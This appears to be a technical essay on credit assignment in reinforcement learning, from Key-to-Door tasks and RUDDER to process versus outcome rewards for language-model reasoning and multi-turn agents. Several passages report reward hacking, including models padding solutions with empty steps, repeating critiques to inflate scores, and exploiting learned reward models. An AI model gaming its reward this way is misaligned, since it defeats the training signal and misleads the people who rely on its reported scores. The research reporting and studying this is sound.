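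Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, after about one hour of robot data for each. The training also included reinforcement learning, so these rates are not due to imitation alone. Physical Intelligence writes that it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. For phone packaging, training on demonstrations and human corrections had reached a 79.2% success rate before the fleet of robots began to learn from its own attempts.

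Generalist told The Robot Report that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful. At 99%, a robot that packs 1,000 boxes a day will spoil about ten of them. Large collections seem to reduce the number of demonstrations a new task requires. IoT Tech News reports that a later model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. That demonstration has to be good, since the model has no other example of the task.

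## Key-and-door tasks, where the reward comes long after the decision

A laundry robot's value function can detect progress because a half-folded shirt looks different from a crumpled one. In other tasks, the decisive action has no visible effect until much later. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) studied such tasks in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, using a test called Key-to-Door.

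The agent (the learning program) moves through three rooms. In the first it can pick up a key, which earns nothing. In the second it collects apples for points. The third has a reward behind a door, which the agent can open only if it has the key. In most of Hung and colleagues' tasks the middle room lasts 30 seconds, or about 450 steps. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) uses a smaller version on a grid, with 15 steps in the first room, 60 in the second and up to 10 in the third. Each apple earns 1 point and opening the door earns 5.

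A person could label the right action immediately, because people know what keys are for, but the agent starts without that knowledge. The test represents tasks in which nobody knows beforehand which early decision will matter.

### Why the usual methods miss the key

Discounting makes the reward at the door worth almost nothing at the time the agent could take the key. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps between the key and the door, only 0.7% of the reward remains (0.99^500). A reward of 5 at the door is then worth about 0.03, while a reward of 1 for an apple ten steps away is worth 0.9. An eligibility trace can fade even faster. With λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of a correction reaches a decision made 100 steps earlier.

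Bootstrapping can pass the reward back one step at a time, but only if the predictions in the middle room depend on whether the agent has the key. If nothing on the screen shows whether it has the key and the agent doesn't remember, the value estimate averages the two cases. Learning is slow even when the agent can tell them apart. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

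Without discounting or bootstrapping, the agent learns from the full reward at the door, but also from every reward it collects between the key and the door. Suppose that opening the door gives a reward of 5, and that the agent takes the key in 20% of episodes and then always opens the door. The middle room holds 4 or 16 apples with equal chance, each worth 1, and the agent collects them all. An episode with the key and 4 apples has a return of 9, while an episode without the key and with 16 apples has a return of 16. Comparing only these two episodes would make taking the key look like a mistake, even though it adds 5 to the return.

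Hung and colleagues worked out how much this noise harms a method such as REINFORCE. They divided the squared length of the average update by the variance of the update, and showed that this signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

‖average update‖² / (C × variance of the apple rewards + variance without the middle room)

where C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate, doubling their variance halves the ratio. In one of their tasks the variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. If a door paid 10 points, a learner that already knew to check the key would need about 50 episodes with it and 50 without it to detect the difference at two standard errors.

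The experiments suggest that the noise from the apple rewards does more harm than the delay. In a related task, the agent has to look for a coloured square in the first room so that it can choose the matching one in the third. Agents with γ close to 1 learned this when the apples were worth nothing, learned it more slowly when apples were worth one point, and failed when they were worth five. In Key-to-Door, a plain recurrent network with no discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, and did worse as the variance rose.

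### What credit should measure

Pignatelli and colleagues' survey describes three sources of difficulty, one of which is delay. Another is that most actions may have little influence on the result, either because the environment is very random or because success is possible in only a few situations. The third is that many routes may lead to the same result, so no single decision is necessary. Programs can usually still find a good policy in this case, because good policies are common. But they tend to stop exploring after finding a few, so their estimates for the other routes stay poor.

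The survey also proposes a common form for the many definitions of credit. An assignment function K takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns the influence of the action on reaching the goal:

K(context, action, goal) = influence

The credit assignment problem is then to approximate a chosen K from limited experience. The advantage fits this form, with the current situation as the context and the return as the goal. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a measure guides improvement and how easily a program can learn it, and they do not name one correct K. Q-values are fairly easy to learn, but they capture only a statistical association and can fail when the environment changes. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable under such changes, but is much harder to learn from experience.

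Key-and-door tasks also separate credit assignment from exploration. The first time an agent takes the key and opens the door, it does so by chance. Exploration is how the agent finds such episodes, and credit assignment is how it learns from them. Nobody knows what rate of success a given method needs before it starts to improve. The survey suggests comparing methods by this rate, since a method that needs fewer successful episodes can solve harder tasks.

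### Moving the reward back to the key

RUDDER, short for Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards, turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. A recurrent network trains on complete episodes to predict the total return at every step, using what has happened so far. The program then pays the agent the change in the prediction. If the network predicts perfectly, the average new reward at step t is

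Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where Q refers to the original task, with the whole return paid at the end.

In the example with 4 or 16 apples, the network predicts a return of 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 before the agent reaches the key. If the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 15, so that step earns +4. If the agent leaves it, the prediction falls to 10 and the step earns −1. The number of apples changes the prediction only in the middle room, so it doesn't affect the reward for the key. Opening the door earns nothing more, because the prediction already included the door's reward. The agent can now judge each decision by its average immediate reward.

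These changes in prediction resemble Sutton's TD errors, but the network learns its predictions from complete returns by ordinary supervised learning, so the reward at the door does not have to spread back one step at a time. At the end of the episode, the program adds the difference between the actual return and the final prediction, which keeps the total reward unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this also leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the network predicts badly. Bad predictions can still slow learning by creating misleading rewards along the way.

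The network may also ignore the key because a single image of the agent at the door with the key in its hand is enough to predict the return, so the network need not learn that picking up the key mattered. RUDDER therefore gives the network the difference between each step and the one before it. The key's appearance in the agent's hand is one such difference, and it occurs only once.

In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' tests, the agent makes 20 moves, but only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other start gains 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the better opening exponentially faster than both TD methods and methods that add intermediate rewards.

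The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and trained the combination on 52 Atari games. It had a higher final score than plain PPO in 29 games and a lower one in 23, a split that could easily be chance. The gains were clearer in four games they had selected for their long delays before reward. In Bowling, for example, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The prediction network takes extra time to train and has trouble with very long sequences, so for Atari they limited it to stretches of 500 frames.

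Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest that recorded games by human experts could speed up learning, because the network could pick out the decisive actions in them. Nobody would have to grade the games. A useful action would earn a reward even in a game that ended badly, because the network would attribute the bad result to the later mistakes.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER. One learns a reward for each step directly, so that the rewards add up to the return. A simpler one, IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the return, as Minsky considered doing for a game of a million decisions. A third, RRD, fits the return using random subsets of steps, as a compromise between accuracy and the difficulty of dividing up the whole episode.

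### Remembering the key at the door

Hung and colleagues' own method, Temporal Value Transport, uses an agent that stores every step in a memory it can search. To predict its reward at the door, the agent learns to look up whether it took the key. This search also identifies which earlier moment is relevant. The program then adds the value predicted at the door to the reward at that moment:

r_t ← r_t + α × w_t × V(door)

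Here w_t is the weight that the search gave to step t, and α is a constant. With α = 0.9, a weight of 0.8 and a predicted value of 5, taking the key earns an extra 3.6 points. The calculation does not include the apples. The program adds these points only when the search signal is strong and the remembered step is too far back for ordinary discounting to handle.

Temporal Value Transport was the only method in the main comparison that learned to fetch the key reliably. In the first room, the return it learned from had nearly 100 times less variance than the undiscounted return. The method also solved a five-stage version, in which the agent needed a key to see a coloured square, then had to choose the matching square after another round of apples.

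The agent may search its memory for other reasons, and the program then rewards a moment that did not matter. Hung and colleagues checked for this problem by trying the method on ordinary tasks that did not need credit assigned over long delays. It usually made little difference, but performance was slightly worse on one task.

Raposo and colleagues used regression instead of a memory search. Their network predicts each reward from the current situation and from contributions by all the earlier ones:

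r_t ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) × Σ c(s_k), for k < t

The term b covers whatever the current situation explains by itself, such as the reward for reaching an apple. Each c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier situation, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that controls whether those contributions count now. At the door, only episodes with the key pay 5 points, so the network learns a high c for the moment when the agent takes it. Raposo and colleagues call c a synthetic return. The program pays it to the agent immediately, replacing the ordinary reward with

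α c(s_t) + β r_t

where α and β set the balance between the two.

In the grid version of Key-to-Door, a standard agent learned to collect apples but did not learn to fetch the key consistently. An agent with synthetic returns learned to do both. The method also worked on the Atari game Skiing, where penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end. Its best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57, a much more elaborate program. But results varied a lot between runs and depended heavily on the settings.

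The formula assumes that earlier situations contribute to the reward at only one later moment. It also does not determine which of several equally good predictors gets the credit. An agent that takes the key also leaves the first room carrying it, so the network could assign the 5 points to leaving with the key rather than to picking it up.

### Judging an action once the result is known

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the usual question. Q-values estimate what will follow an action, whereas their method estimates how likely the action was, given what followed. Let π(a|s) be the policy's probability of an action, and let h(a|s,s_k) be the probability that the agent took it, given that it later reached situation s_k. The advantage of the action is its immediate gain over the policy's average, plus the average over episodes of

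Σ (h(a|s,s_k) / π(a|s) − 1) γ^k r_k

For the agent that takes the key 20% of the time, π = 0.2. If the door opens, the agent must have taken the key, so h = 1 and the ratio h/π is 5. The 5 points at the door then count as (5 − 1) × 5 = 20. The agent earns them in 20% of episodes, so the advantage of taking the key is +4 if γ = 1. For leaving the key, h = 0 and the same calculation gives −1. The number of apples gives no information about whether the agent took the key, so the ratio for the apple rewards is 1. They are therefore multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0 and add no noise. Every episode also provides information about the action the agent did not take.

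The program can learn h by supervised learning, with the two situations as input and the action the agent took as the label. Nobody has to write these labels by hand, because the agent produces them as it acts.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the hindsight method on small tasks. In one, the first choice determines whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, but all the situations in between look the same. Bootstrapping failed because it had to pass through these identical situations. Averaging complete returns worked, but it got worse as the intermediate rewards got noisier. The hindsight method handled the noise best.

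Estimating h is the weak point. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 1. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning h efficiently from limited data as an unsolved practical problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also addresses the difficulty of estimating this ratio.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* keeps the return but changes the baseline. It gives the example of Alice, who is new in town and joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her side wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be very good. REINFORCE would make all of Alice's actions more likely. Before the game she could only assume an even chance of winning, but afterwards she can compare the win with what she should have expected with Megan on her side. The estimate of the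 advantage becomes

return − V(s, Φ)

where Φ is information that the agent gets later but did not influence. In the example with the key, Φ can be the number of apples in the middle room.

| Episode | Return | Ordinary baseline (11) | Baseline that includes the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, 16 apples | 21 | +10 | +4 |
| Key, 4 apples | 9 | −2 | +4 |
| No key, 16 apples | 16 | +5 | −1 |
| No key, 4 apples | 4 | −7 | −1 |

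The baseline must not include effects of the action. If Φ recorded whether the door had opened, V would already contain the 5 points and picking up the key would get no credit. When Φ is independent of the action, the update is correct on average, and the advantage estimate varies no more than with an ordinary baseline. The program usually has to learn which information meets this condition, which is difficult.

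### Remembering and assigning credit

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent's memory separately from its ability to assign credit. The paper defines the credit assignment length of a situation as the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more, on average, than every worse action. The credit assignment length of a whole task is the longest such length that an optimal policy meets. In Key-to-Door, this is the full episode, because taking the key earns nothing until the door opens. Yet the task needs little memory, since the right move in the last room is to walk to the door whether or not the agent has the key.

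The simplest test is a long corridor that ends in a junction with a goal on one side. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which side the goal is on and has to remember it. Any wrong step along the corridor brings an immediate penalty, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, this information is one step to the left of the start, and the agent has to learn to take that step even though the reward comes only at the end.

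Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with transformers, which can refer directly to any earlier step. In the passive maze, transformers succeeded even when they had to remember the goal for 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. Credit assignment is probably why the transformers failed, since they reached the junction and had remembered the goal for much longer in the passive maze. Both also struggled in Key-to-Door at 250 steps.

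Transformers helped with credit assignment over about 100 steps. Adding layers improved them further at lengths up to 100 or 120 steps, but not beyond. The networks were all small and learned by standard reinforcement learning, without any of the special credit assignment methods. The measure of length also ignores noise in the intermediate rewards, which was very harmful in Hung and colleagues' experiments.

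### Larger tasks and recent work

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mazes, grids and a few video games. Harutyunyan and colleagues left open whether their method would work with large neural networks. Recent work has improved on particular weaknesses but has not shown that any one method works across a wide range of large tasks.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell skill from luck over 100 steps. An early choice leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward, or to one where the reward depends on chance. The method compares what happened with what would have happened under a different action and the same noise, so the noise cancels. It beat all the other methods with a lot of added noise, but without noise several standard methods did as well or better. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches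 end in the same observation, which does not reveal the early choice.

In *SpikeCredit*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with four simulated robots that got a reward only at the end of an episode. Their method gives each step a share of the final reward, and the shares add up to 1. It estimates the shares from the activity of a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, and from the robot's state, movement and effort. The researchers chose these cues, so the method still uses some human knowledge of what matters. All the shares are positive, so a bad step in a successful episode still gets some credit.

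The robots' final scores were about 8 to 19 times those of a similar network trained only on the final reward. The ratios are probably this large because the comparison network had learned so little. On Swimmer, one of the four robots, the method scored more than twice as high as a baseline that received a reward at every step, which is a stronger result. Researchers are also applying hindsight methods to language-model agents, whose episodes can contain a hundred turns.

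## Step labels and final answers in mathematical reasoning

A language model's written solution to a mathematics problem is also an episode. Each token is a decision, or each line of working if a larger unit is more convenient, and a program can check the final answer against the known one. Credit assignment is easier here than on a road because the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A program can also restart a solution from any point by giving the model the text up to there, whereas a driver can't return to the junction and try the other road on the same morning.

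Researchers call a reward for the final answer an outcome reward and a reward for an intermediate step a process reward. Either can come from a reward model, a network trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether final answers were right, and a process reward model learns from labels on the steps.

### 800,000 labelled steps

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for individual steps in GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step as good, neutral or bad. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that had the wrong final answer. Choosing examples this way, known as active learning, made the labels considerably more useful.

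OpenAI used the resulting process reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, but not to train the model that wrote them. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome labels at about 8%, which means an outcome reward model would have been right on about 72% of the problems. It also estimates that training the reward model took about 0.001% as much compute as originally training the language model, so the main expense was probably the labelling.

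If a labeller took 30 seconds per step, 800,000 steps would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a university group but practical for a large company. It is also far less than the half a million hours in the largest collection of robot demonstrations.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

A year earlier, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had found much less difference between the two kinds of label. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, they measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. In every row of the table, the program chose from 96 solutions per problem.

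| Training | How the program chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

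Training on final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating complete human solutions, with far less labelling. The resulting reasoning was less sound, which matters if a student will read the solution. The figures for faulty steps are very uncertain because they come from only 200 problems per system and depend on how the raters' judgments are combined. The 12.4% figure would have been 2.1% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, or 22.8% if one rater was enough.

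For the process reward model, labellers marked only the first major mistake in each solution. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels. Although the problems were grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues had already thrown out about 20% of the data because labellers disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This may be because faulty reasoning on these problems rarely leads to the right whole number, so correct steps are a good guide to a correct answer. When they used that reward model to train the language model, instead of rewarding right answers directly, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that a reward model trained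 only on final answers may not learn as much about individual steps outside GSM8K.

OpenAI's result may differ from that of Uesato and colleagues because the problems were different. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, suggest that outcome labels are good enough for GSM8K because its solutions need fewer steps. In one of their comparisons, scoring steps beat scoring whole solutions by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 4.1 on MATH, which fits the idea that step labels help more when solutions have more steps. OpenAI also had about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

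### One number for every token

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a method that does not score steps at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

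Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a right answer contains a page on a failed method before the one that works, that page still gets +1.73. If a wrong answer contains nine sound lines and a mistake in the tenth, all ten lines get −0.58.

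This method is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline, plus a rescaling and limits on how far the policy can move. Comparing answers can still separate some good decisions from bad ones. If all eight answers open with the same line, the updates for that line sum to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If both right answers and two of the wrong ones open by factoring an equation, while the other four expand it, factoring gets 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3 and expanding gets −2.3. Later lines are harder to compare because the answers soon diverge. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no training signal, since no answer differs from the average.

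DeepSeek first trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning, without human solutions to imitate in this stage. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

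DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from far fewer answers per question than the arithmetic of the ±1 game suggests it would need. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME 2025 problems average about 23,000 tokens. If each token were an independent and equally important choice, a learner would need about 92,000 episodes to begin to tell the good choices from the bad. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so it trained on at most a few dozen answers to each. The tokens in a solution are evidently not much like the choices in that game. The model could already solve some of the problems before this training, many tokens make no difference to the result, and a habit such as checking the working can help on thousands of other questions.

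### Credit from continuations

Wang and colleagues replaced human labellers with a language model. To label a step, the model writes several continuations from that point, and a program checks how many reach the right answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's Q-value. Under the hard label, a step is good if at least one continuation succeeds. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step. AlphaGo Zero had similarly labelled its moves by looking ahead.

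Hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, matched human judgement on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K when a large model wrote four continuations per step. Adding more continuations lowered the accuracy because it gave the model more chances to recover from a bad step. If the model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, at least one continuation will succeed 34% of the time with four attempts and 57% of the time with eight.

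The labels therefore measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. One of Wang and colleagues' examples concerns an arithmetic sequence with first term 18 and common difference d. The process reward model preferred a solution with the right final answer and scored its second step at 0.85. But that step, as printed, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, and the correct sum is 108 + 15d.

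Even so, the automatic labels produced a better reward model for MATH than PRM800K did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to having four times as many labels. They also note that PRM800K's labels were for solutions by GPT-4, whereas the reward model had to judge solutions by open models that wrote differently. This is distribution shift again, and it makes hand labels less durable than they seem. The automatic labels had the same problem after further training. Training Mistral-7B, a small language model, with the reward model raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for training with an outcome reward model. But the reward model was then slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing among the improved model's solutions. Wang and colleagues thought the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

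Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, avoid this problem by having the current model write new continuations throughout training. They sample from just before a step and just after it, and take the difference in success:

advantage of a step = (success rate after it) − (success rate before it)

If 4 of 8 continuations from before the step succeed and 6 of 8 from after it succeed, every token in the step gets +0.25. A sound step in a solution that later fails can now receive credit, and a useless detour in a successful solution gets about zero.

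The estimates are noisy, however. With 8 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) = 0.18. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is 0.25, as large as the effect in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point. The noise is smaller when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Because the estimates are right on average, the errors also tend to cancel over many updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations by default. Accuracy was lower with three and lower still with one, but even those worked fairly well.

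The method replaces PPO's value network, which has the same role as the critic that helped so much in pole balancing. Here the critic was poor at ranking steps. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether it could pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. They determined the best step from 256 continuations of each. Yet by a standard measure the network explained 70–90% of the variation in returns. Its estimates probably tracked the difficulty of each problem, which accounts for much of that variation, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

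Generating all the continuations made each update up to twice as slow for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion. But each update improved the models enough that the larger one still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third. The method also beat GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH. The models were fairly small and their solutions were short, and a 20,000-token solution would need far more computation per step.

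Most of the steps that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined hardly changed the chance of success. This helps to explain why GRPO works, since giving such steps the wrong credit does limited harm. Zhang cautions that feeding a text back into a model to continue it does not restore the model's exact internal state, which can add noise to any estimate based on continuations. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure this noise.

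### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, where one paragraph may contain a calculation, a doubt and a change of plan, and hard to determine whether a step was correct. Labels produced by models could be unsatisfactory, and human labelling would not scale. The researchers also write that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score highly without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to stop this takes more computing and complicates the rest of training.

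*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also reports such hacking in practice. Models trained on process rewards learned to produce nonsense or unnecessary steps. Extra steps might raise the total reward because the step scores are added together. If each step can score up to 1 and a harmless one scores 0.9, a ten-step solution totals 9 points, and adding five empty steps raises this to 13.5. The paper proposes capping the rewards and using the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the total can't keep growing. With these changes, process rewards improved training for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

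*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learned to write critiques. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model had started repeating the same critique. The researchers noticed the problem because they were still measuring the outcome.

DeepSeek's researchers found process rewards good for choosing among finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used them, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also tried the kind of tree search that had worked in Go, but a text has far more possible continuations than a board position, and they could not train a value model good enough to guide the search.

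The DeepSeek-R1 researchers kept learned rewards in later training for tasks without a checkable answer. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model had compared, and one for safety on 106,000 labelled responses. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

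### When outcome labels are nearly as good in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome labels are inherently less informative than step labels or whether existing algorithms just make poor use of them. They assume that the return is the sum of a hidden reward for each step, and that the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded returns, then trains on them as if somebody had labelled every step. With n episodes, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

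T^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be the true one, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a situation and how often the policy that produced the recordings does.

C concerns single decisions, not whole episodes. Suppose that an episode has 20 choices between two actions, that earlier choices don't affect later situations, and that the recorded choices are random. A policy that always chooses correctly takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the recordings, so C = 2. The same policy produces the perfect episode about a million times as often (2^20). Researchers had feared that learning from outcomes would depend on the ratio for whole episodes. Jia and colleagues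 proved that the ratio for single decisions is enough, because many episodes pass through the same situation, which allows the learner to separate what happened before it from what happened after.

Outcome labels are therefore nearly as good as step labels in the sense that the number of episodes needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the horizon T. But if T doubles, the bound still requires eight times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

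The result is also much weaker for written solutions than the paper's title suggests. In a text, the situation before each token includes all the earlier tokens, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again. In the 20-choice example, the situation before the last correct choice would occur in only one of about 500,000 recordings, and C would be about a million after all. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action. Their guarantee is better suited to a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes. A language model may still benefit if it treats similar texts alike, but the theorem does not cover that case.

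They also proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Suppose, for example, that an easy approach to a problem always earns 0.6 for a partial answer. A harder approach earns 1 if the next step is right and 0 otherwise, and the current model gets that step right 10% of the time. The model picks between the two approaches at random, so the value at the start is 0.35.

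| | Actual return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy approach | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Harder approach, done correctly | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

A model trained on the sum of Q-values would choose the easy approach and lose 0.4 points. The advantages always sum to the actual return minus the starting value, so they preserve the correct ranking. This favours VinePPO's value differences over the success rates that Math-Shepherd uses as labels, although training on those labels did improve accuracy.

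### A teacher that grades each token

Another way to get a signal for every token is to use a stronger model as a teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on solutions written by the teacher, which is behaviour cloning and leads to the usual distribution shift. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher grades it. The teacher reads the student's text and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. The score for a token is

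log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The score is log 0.1 = −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to write that token there. If the student gives 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.9, the score is +0.4. The average score over the student's possible choices is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and negative otherwise.

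This is close to DAgger, with a machine instead of a human driver as the teacher. The teacher can score thousands of tokens in one pass, without generating continuations or waiting for a final answer.

The grade does not depend on the final answer, however, so the student can learn the teacher's errors along with its skills. A good but unusual step may get a low score because the teacher would have done something else. The teacher may also approve a step that it could build on but the student could not. As with Stockfish's scores in chess, somebody must first build a labeller that is better than the student, which may itself require learning from final answers.

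### Step labels in 2026

GRPO and final-answer rewards are still widely used, and much of the research published in 2026 is about adding step-level information to them. In a survey of work up to July 2026, Zhang counts 56 methods designed mainly for credit assignment in language models. Of these, 21 are for reasoning, and most of the rest are for agents that use tools over many turns. The count reflects what researchers are working on and doesn't measure how many companies use these methods. Outsiders can't tell from a company's results in mathematics how it trained its models unless it also describes the method.

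Researchers still use the hand-made labels from 2023. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a process reward model on 20% of PRM800K, after removing duplicates, and on a larger set of solutions labelled only by their final answers. Mixing them makes sense because the cheap final-answer labels can provide variety and the expensive step labels can show where the errors are.

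Learned reward models remain unreliable outside the problems they trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to critique each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process rewards as the main reward, because a policy can exploit their systematic errors. Its method adds step-level supervision to GRPO but uses a verifier to control when that supervision applies.

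Some researchers are replacing learned scores with exact checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a model build programs from components with declared input and output types. Software can then check every step against these declarations, without human labels or a reward model that could be fooled. This check can show that the components fit together, but not that they were the right ones to choose. The paper also describes recent work that uses formal verification tools, which check reasoning by strict logical rules, to produce labels for training a step verifier.

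Human step labels may be most useful where checking the result is slow. A program can check the answer to a competition problem in a fraction of a second, but testing a biology protocol may mean carrying it out in a laboratory. An expert who spots a wrong step on paper can make that experiment unnecessary. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step-by-step scoring to biology protocols, using a new labelled set, and others have done the same for medicine.

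## Language-model agents that get one result for a hundred turns

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search, an edit to a file or a request for a web page. A program carries out the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. When the agent finishes trying to fix a bug, an automatic test suite either passes or fails, and this result is often the only reward for the episode.

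*SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early system for fixing bugs in real software projects. With GPT-4, the system averaged about 15 turns on the tasks it solved. In *SWE-Master* (2026), most solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns. Zhang cites one setup in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Agents that operate a desktop computer can take 100 turns and use a million tokens. In the *SWE-Master* data, success rates fell as the number of turns rose. Harder bugs take longer, so this doesn't show that extra turns do harm.

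### The same penalty for every turn

Suppose a program displays the wrong dates, and the project contains two files that handle dates, one of them no longer in use. At turn 3, the agent decides that the bug is in the unused file. Over the next 61 turns it reads that file carefully, writes a sensible fix and corrects its typing errors, but nothing it does affects the program, and the tests fail. Under GRPO, if two of eight episodes of this task succeeded, every token the model wrote in this one gets an advantage of −0.58. The update makes good habits, such as rereading a file after editing it, a little less likely along with the mistake.

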